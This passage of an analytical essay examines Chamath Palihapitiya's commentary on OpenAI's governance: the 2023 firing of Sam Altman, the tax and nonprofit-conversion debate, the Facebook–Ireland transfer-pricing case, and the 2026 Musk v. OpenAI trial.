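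Taylor and Summers also wrote that they found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. This is weak evidence of how he treated the previous board, and he had good reason to be open with directors who had just replaced the ones who fired him. For the earlier period, they relied on the WilmerHale review, which they had commissioned.

The law firm interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. It found that the firing resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman. It ruled out worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe and secure, how fast the company was developing them, the state of its finances and what it had told investors. The firm also concluded that the board's original public statement had described its reasons accurately. Taylor told reporters that the directors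 had acted in good faith, KION reported.

The lawyers criticised the board for moving quickly, without notifying key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They found that it had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A board may remove a chief executive without being obliged to, so this finding does not mean that the dismissal was unjustified. According to Tech Brew, the investigation did not produce a written report, so outsiders cannot check the lawyers' reasoning in detail.

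Sutskever testified that one of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots to support his complaints about Altman. The result was the 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent it only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he worried that it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. Sutskever thought the right response was to fire Altman.

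The memo's evidence was weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had repeated her second-hand account of Altman's departure from the start-up incubator Y Combinator without checking it with the executive she was quoting. He also accepted her account of a dispute over the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released that month. He admitted he had no first-hand knowledge of whether the model went through the review. The memo suggested people the board might talk to, but he did not recall discussing this with the other directors. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

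When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever to assess the process, he called it "rushed" and attributed this to the board being "inexperienced" in board matters. This supports what Calacanis and Sacks had said two years earlier, although McCauley had been a director of OpenAI since 2018. It also complicates Palihapitiya's defence of D'Angelo. It was not irrational for D'Angelo to ask for documents before acting, but he also voted on a file that nobody had properly checked.

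More testimony followed in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, which Musk lost. Toner told the jury there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and doubts about whether the directors could believe what Altman told them. Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Altman denied being dishonest. He said there had been "misunderstandings" and "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

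These accounts make it very unlikely that a sudden panic over Q* caused the firing. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures earlier in 2023 gave him one. The law firm found, and Toner also said, that no technical advance prompted the decision, although Toner and the new board disagreed about almost everything else. The same findings count against the reports, repeated in Palihapitiya's November essay, that Sutskever acted because Altman was commercialising too fast.

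Safety still mattered to the directors in a less dramatic way. McCauley testified that they doubted their oversight of the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever told the court that Altman's behavior did not serve any large aim, including building AGI safely, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Directors who distrust a chief executive are more alarmed if they believe he may soon control a dangerous technology, even if no particular product has frightened them.

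Palihapitiya had expected the story to come out in "leak after leak". Journalists did obtain much of it, but the fullest evidence came from Toner's public interview and from sworn testimony. Both explanations he had left open were partly true. The directors had substantial reasons to distrust Altman, and they acted on them hastily.

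## Tax, conversion and his later views on lab governance

### The tax argument of March 2024

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman at the end of February 2024. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and he accused its leaders of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. Palihapitiya and his co-hosts discussed the suit about a week later in the All-In episode *Elon sues OpenAI, Apple's decline, TikTok ban, Bitcoin $100K?*.

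Sacks thought Musk had two complaints. The first was that OpenAI had promised donors an open-source nonprofit and then become a closed, profit-seeking company. The second was that if founders could build a company with untaxed donations and then convert it, every founder would do so. Palihapitiya added that OpenAI had used Musk's name to raise money, but said the tax question mattered more than anyone's emotions or emails. In his view, Musk had found a "big gaping loophole", and California, the US Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) all had a financial incentive to see it closed.

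The arrangement that worried him has four steps:

1. Donors give money to a charity and deduct the gifts from their taxable income.
2. The charity, which pays no tax on the donations, hires researchers and develops a technology.
3. The charity sets up a company and moves the researchers and the technology into it.
4. Investors and employees receive interests in the company, and some of them sell at a profit.

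The tax saved this way is smaller than "gaping" suggests. A donor who gave $38 million and paid tax at 40 percent would save about $15 million but still be $23 million poorer and own no shares. A young company that loses money owes little or no income tax, so exempting it costs the government little. Employees who sell their interests owe tax on the gains like anyone else.

The public loses a great deal only if the charity transfers its technology for less than it is worth. US law already forbids charities from enriching their insiders, and the IRS can impose penalty taxes or revoke a charity's tax exemption. That rule is hard to enforce when nobody knows what the technology is worth, and Palihapitiya had experienced a dispute of that kind at Facebook.

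### Facebook's transfer to Ireland

Palihapitiya called the Facebook case "much more benign". He said the company had moved a lot of its intellectual property to Ireland in return for a payment. A few years later, when everyone understood how valuable Facebook was, the payment "did not seem correct". He spent years giving depositions and interviews.

The transaction took effect on 15 September 2010, according to the U.S. Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025). Facebook's American parent company and its Irish subsidiary agreed to develop future versions of the platform together. The parent kept the rights for the United States and Canada, and the subsidiary got them for the rest of the world. Each would pay future development costs in proportion to the benefits it expected.

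The subsidiary also had to pay for what the parent had already built, including the technology, the brand, and Facebook's relationships with users, advertisers and app developers outside North America. The two companies put a single value on all of this and used it to calculate annual payments. A lower value left more of the foreign profit in Ireland, where the tax rate was lower. From 2010 to 2016 the subsidiary paid the parent more than $14 billion in royalties and cost-sharing payments, according to International Tax Review's *The IRS takes Facebook to court over its Irish tax structure*.

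Facebook had valued the parent's contribution at $6.3 billion. The IRS sent the company a notice in July 2016 demanding more tax, and later argued that the contribution was worth $19.945 billion. Facebook challenged the demand in the Tax Court. The two sides disagreed about future revenue, what the subsidiary could have earned without the deal, and the discount rate used to convert future profits into present value.

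Small changes in the discount rate can greatly change a business's valuation. Suppose a business will earn $1 billion next year and its profits will then grow by 5 percent a year forever. It is worth $12.5 billion at a discount rate of 13 percent, but $6.7 billion at 20 percent.

In May 2025, the court accepted the IRS's valuation method, upheld the regulations behind it, and agreed that the subsidiary should have paid a larger share of development costs. But it found that the IRS had used the wrong inputs. *A Tale of Two Wins*, a summary by the accounting firm Weaver, reports that the court cut the value to $7.8 billion. This was about 24 percent more than Facebook's figure and less than half of the IRS's.

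Commentators judged the result differently. Bloomberg Government's *Facebook Mostly Loses on Intangibles Valuation in Tax Court* stressed the legal arguments, most of which Facebook lost. But Facebook's valuation was much closer to the court's than the IRS's was. The judge told the two sides to recalculate the tax. Facebook had warned investors that it might owe up to $9 billion if the IRS's position held for later years, though the court's lower value should reduce that sum. A second case, covering 2011 and 2013, was still open.

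The ruling supports Palihapitiya's recollection that Facebook had set the price too low. However, the court raised the value by only $1.5 billion, which does not support his description of a "huge" tax advantage, at least from the mispricing.

### The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and the limits of the analogy

Facebook and OpenAI both moved a young technology between organisations under common control, so no outside buyer tested the price. Both technologies later became far more valuable, which made the original terms look suspicious.

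The two cases differ in who stood to lose. Facebook's shareholders owned both the American parent and the Irish subsidiary, so a low price mainly moved their profits to a country with lower taxes. OpenAI's charity existed to benefit the public, while investors and employees held interests in the capped-profit company. A low price there would have moved money meant for the public to those investors and employees. State attorneys general are responsible for protecting charitable assets, so they had at least as much reason to act as the tax authorities Palihapitiya emphasised.

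Friedberg answered the loophole argument with the example of a charity that had profited from investing in a company. His sister worked at the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, which funded research into an inherited disease of the lungs and digestive system. By his account, the foundation invested $40 million in a company called Aurora Biosciences in 2000, and another $60 million after the drug maker Vertex bought it. The company discovered a drug in 2005, and US regulators approved it in 2012. The foundation then sold its rights for $3.3 billion, 33 times what it had invested, and used the money to fund more research.

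This shows that a charity may finance a profitable company and share in the proceeds, but it does not settle whether OpenAI's charity got a fair deal. As Calacanis pointed out, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation had paid an independent company to find a drug, whereas OpenAI had moved its own staff and inventions into a company it created, and those employees then sold shares. He contrasted OpenAI with Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, which kept a separate board for its for-profit arm, sent the profits back to its foundation and gave employees higher salaries instead of equity.

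Friedberg replied that OpenAI had produced most of its intellectual property after it set up the for-profit company. He was right about its best-known products, since GPT-3 and ChatGPT both came out after 2019. He thought a court would ask whether the charity had received fair value at the time, whether it still owned a meaningful share of the company, and whether it did any charitable work. These questions are better than Palihapitiya's general worry about a loophole because a court or regulator can look up or estimate the answers.

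In the discussion, Sacks repeated the advice that Palihapitiya's firm had given during the crisis. He said founders should "never innovate on structure" and should form an ordinary corporation.

### Altman's missing equity

Palihapitiya raised a different problem with OpenAI's structure in the same episode. Altman held no shares in OpenAI but invested in many other companies, and the hosts wondered whether these investments substituted for pay. Palihapitiya recalled Bill Gates telling Facebook's staff that a platform succeeds when the businesses around it are worth more than the platform itself. If that happened to OpenAI, he said, it would be better to own 0.5 percent of the surrounding businesses than 5 percent of OpenAI itself.

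He imagined businesses around OpenAI worth $10 trillion or more. A chief executive with half a percent of $10 trillion would hold $50 billion, while 5 percent of OpenAI at its $86 billion valuation was worth $4.3 billion. That executive would have more to gain from the companies that dealt with OpenAI than from OpenAI itself. OpenAI's rules about directors' financial stakes would not have covered those outside holdings, because they applied to interests in OpenAI.

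In May 2024 Altman came on All-In for the episode *In conversation with Sam Altman*. Calacanis and Sacks asked most of the questions about the firing, and Palihapitiya contributed little beyond a joke about how briefly Shear had been in charge. Altman said that a couple of directors had called him the morning after the firing to talk about his return. He said he disagreed strongly with their decisions but had "never once doubted their integrity" or their commitment to safe AGI.

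Palihapitiya asked why Altman had no equity. Altman said a majority of the board had to be disinterested. If Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had all held stakes, only three of the six directors on the November 2023 board would have been disinterested, one short of a majority.

Palihapitiya told Altman that having no shares raised "weird questions" about his real motivation and that people suspected an ulterior motive. Altman said he wished he had taken equity so he would never have to answer the question. Calacanis then brought up Altman's side projects and investments in other companies, and asked whether the directors had distrusted his motives. Altman replied that OpenAI would get the equity in any device or chip company. He did not address the companies he had already invested in, which were the subject of Palihapitiya's argument two months earlier.

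Palihapitiya also asked whether Altman preferred to organise OpenAI through small independent teams or central planning, and Altman answered in those terms. After Altman left, Palihapitiya's main conclusion was commercial. He expected OpenAI to be one of four companies that mattered in AI, and he thought the models would become similar enough that the money would be in the services built around them.

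OpenAI's investors shared his concern about equity. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman and the company's finance chief told staff in September 2024 that investors were worried about Altman's lack of a stake. OpenAI was then considering becoming a for-profit benefit corporation, with the nonprofit keeping only a minority share. Altman might have received equity under that plan, but the recapitalisation a year later gave him none.

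### The fight over conversion

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. Calacanis told listeners that the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. Musk asked a federal court to stop the conversion while his case continued, and Meta, Palihapitiya's former employer, urged California's attorney general to block it.

Palihapitiya asked to discuss this on a December 2024 episode of All-In, *DOGE kills its first bill, Zuck vs OpenAI, Google’s AI comeback*. He explained Musk's reasoning that the court should decide before OpenAI converted, because it would be "very messy to go backwards" if Musk won afterwards. He called that "a pretty credible legal argument".

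The judge refused the injunction in March 2025 but offered an early trial. Courts normally stop a transaction in advance only if the person asking is also likely to win the case, so showing that a change would be hard to reverse was not enough. Palihapitiya's practical point still held, because by the time the case reached a jury, the conversion was complete and Musk was asking the court to take apart a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in outside commitments and share value.

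Palihapitiya had treated the conversion as a matter for the tax authorities and Musk's lawyers, but Rose Chan Loui, a charity law specialist who directs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, questioned whether anyone would bargain hard on behalf of the charity. She discussed the plan with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism. She and two colleagues had written that protecting OpenAI's charitable interests was "likely to be a heroic task" given the incentives to make a profit.

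In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the idea of ending the nonprofit's control. The litigator Tyler Whitmer, who had helped write a letter urging regulators to intervene, dismissed the change in 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*. He argued that moving the business into a public benefit corporation would still greatly weaken the nonprofit's ability to direct it.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the recapitalisation in October 2025, after OpenAI agreed to 20 requirements, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the public benefit corporation's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can halt a model's release. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. These conditions partly answer Whitmer's objection, but they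 depend on the foundation's directors' willingness to overrule a business that most of them also help to run.

The foundation received about 26 percent of the new company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the valuation rose steeply. In March 2024 one of the hosts had guessed that the nonprofit owned between 5 and 20 percent. The 26 percent stake is meaningful by Friedberg's test. It is harder to say whether the exchange was fair, because the nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps.

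Suppose, as a simplification, that the old terms paid investors and employees first, up to a combined cap of $500 billion, with the rest going to the charity. If OpenAI eventually paid out $400 billion, the charity would have received nothing under those terms but would get $104 billion from a 26 percent stake. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the charity would have received $4.5 trillion under the old terms but would get $1.3 trillion from the new stake. The charity does better under the new terms if the total payout is below about $676 billion.

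Whether the exchange was fair therefore depends on how much OpenAI will earn. The Tax Court had to judge a similar forecast for Facebook, so Palihapitiya's comparison fits the 2025 recapitalisation better than the transaction he was discussing, the creation of the capped-profit company.

### Testing his forecasts

In March 2024 Palihapitiya predicted that if OpenAI became a "multi-hundred billion dollar behemoth, this will get figured out in court". OpenAI has met that condition, with a valuation of about $500 billion in October 2025, according to All-In Predictions (2025). In November 2025, All-In Predictions rated the forecast too early to call.

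Musk's case then went to trial in Oakland on 27 April 2026. He had withdrawn his first suit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court that August. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR that if Musk had won, the court could have ordered OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it the same day. It ended his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, The Mendocino Voice reported, and the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed with them. According to Fortune (2026), the judge said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Musk's lawyer reserved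 the right to appeal.

The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose (Fortune, 2026). The three-year time limit, counted back from August 2024, reached August 2021, more than two years after OpenAI publicly announced its capped-profit company. In March 2024, Friedberg had pointed to emails in which Musk accepted that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm. Palihapitiya thought then that the emails mattered less than the legal principle, but such emails help show what Musk knew and when.

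Palihapitiya was therefore right that OpenAI's size would force the authorities to deal with its structure, but mostly wrong about how they would do it. Two attorneys general negotiated the terms, the court never ruled on the main question, and there was no tax ruling. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained to the IRS about OpenAI's nonprofit status, but All-In Predictions found no public sign by November 2025 that the agency had taken up the case. Even a victory for Musk would have rested on the law of charitable trusts and would not have closed the "loophole".

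His other legal forecast, from December 2023, was that someone would sue over the AGI determination. All-In Predictions (2025) scored this as right in substance, because Musk's 2024 complaint claimed that GPT-4 was already AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence. That score is generous, because Musk sued over the company's change of direction. No court ruled on whether the board should have declared AGI, and none held a director liable for failing to do so.

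Such a case has also become less likely. Under the agreement OpenAI and Microsoft announced with the recapitalisation, an independent expert panel must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Microsoft would lose much less from a declaration than before, and the directors would no longer make the decision alone, so they would have less need for the insurance Palihapitiya recommended.

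### From governance to competition

Palihapitiya's interest in OpenAI's structure faded as its rivals grew. In the December 2024 episode he spent about a minute on the lawsuit before turning to a chart he found "more interesting". The chart, from the venture firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, showed OpenAI's market share falling from about half to a third in a year while Anthropic's doubled. He compared OpenAI with Myspace, the early leader in social networks that Facebook overtook while he worked at Facebook. He said his own software company had moved from relying on OpenAI to using three or four models and hoped to use 30 or 40.

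If he is right that customers can switch so easily, a safety-minded board has a harder job. A laboratory that delayed a release would lose customers to a competitor within weeks, and its directors would have to justify that loss to the employees and investors they depend on. Palihapitiya asked where the profits would go, but did not draw this conclusion himself.

All-In returned to OpenAI in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis, Datacenter Wars, Market Up on Iran News* (2026), released on 17 April, ten days before the trial began. The outline for the sixteen-minute segment lists three commercial subjects: a leaked memo, OpenAI's turn towards business customers and a reversal in its valuation relative to Anthropic's.

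Palihapitiya has said little about how Anthropic is governed. His main criticism of the company, from May 2025, was that it tended to issue safety warnings when it was raising money. He does not appear to have commented publicly on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and elect directors to its board. His firm warned founders against untested arrangements of this kind in November 2023, but he has not said whether he would apply that advice to Anthropic.
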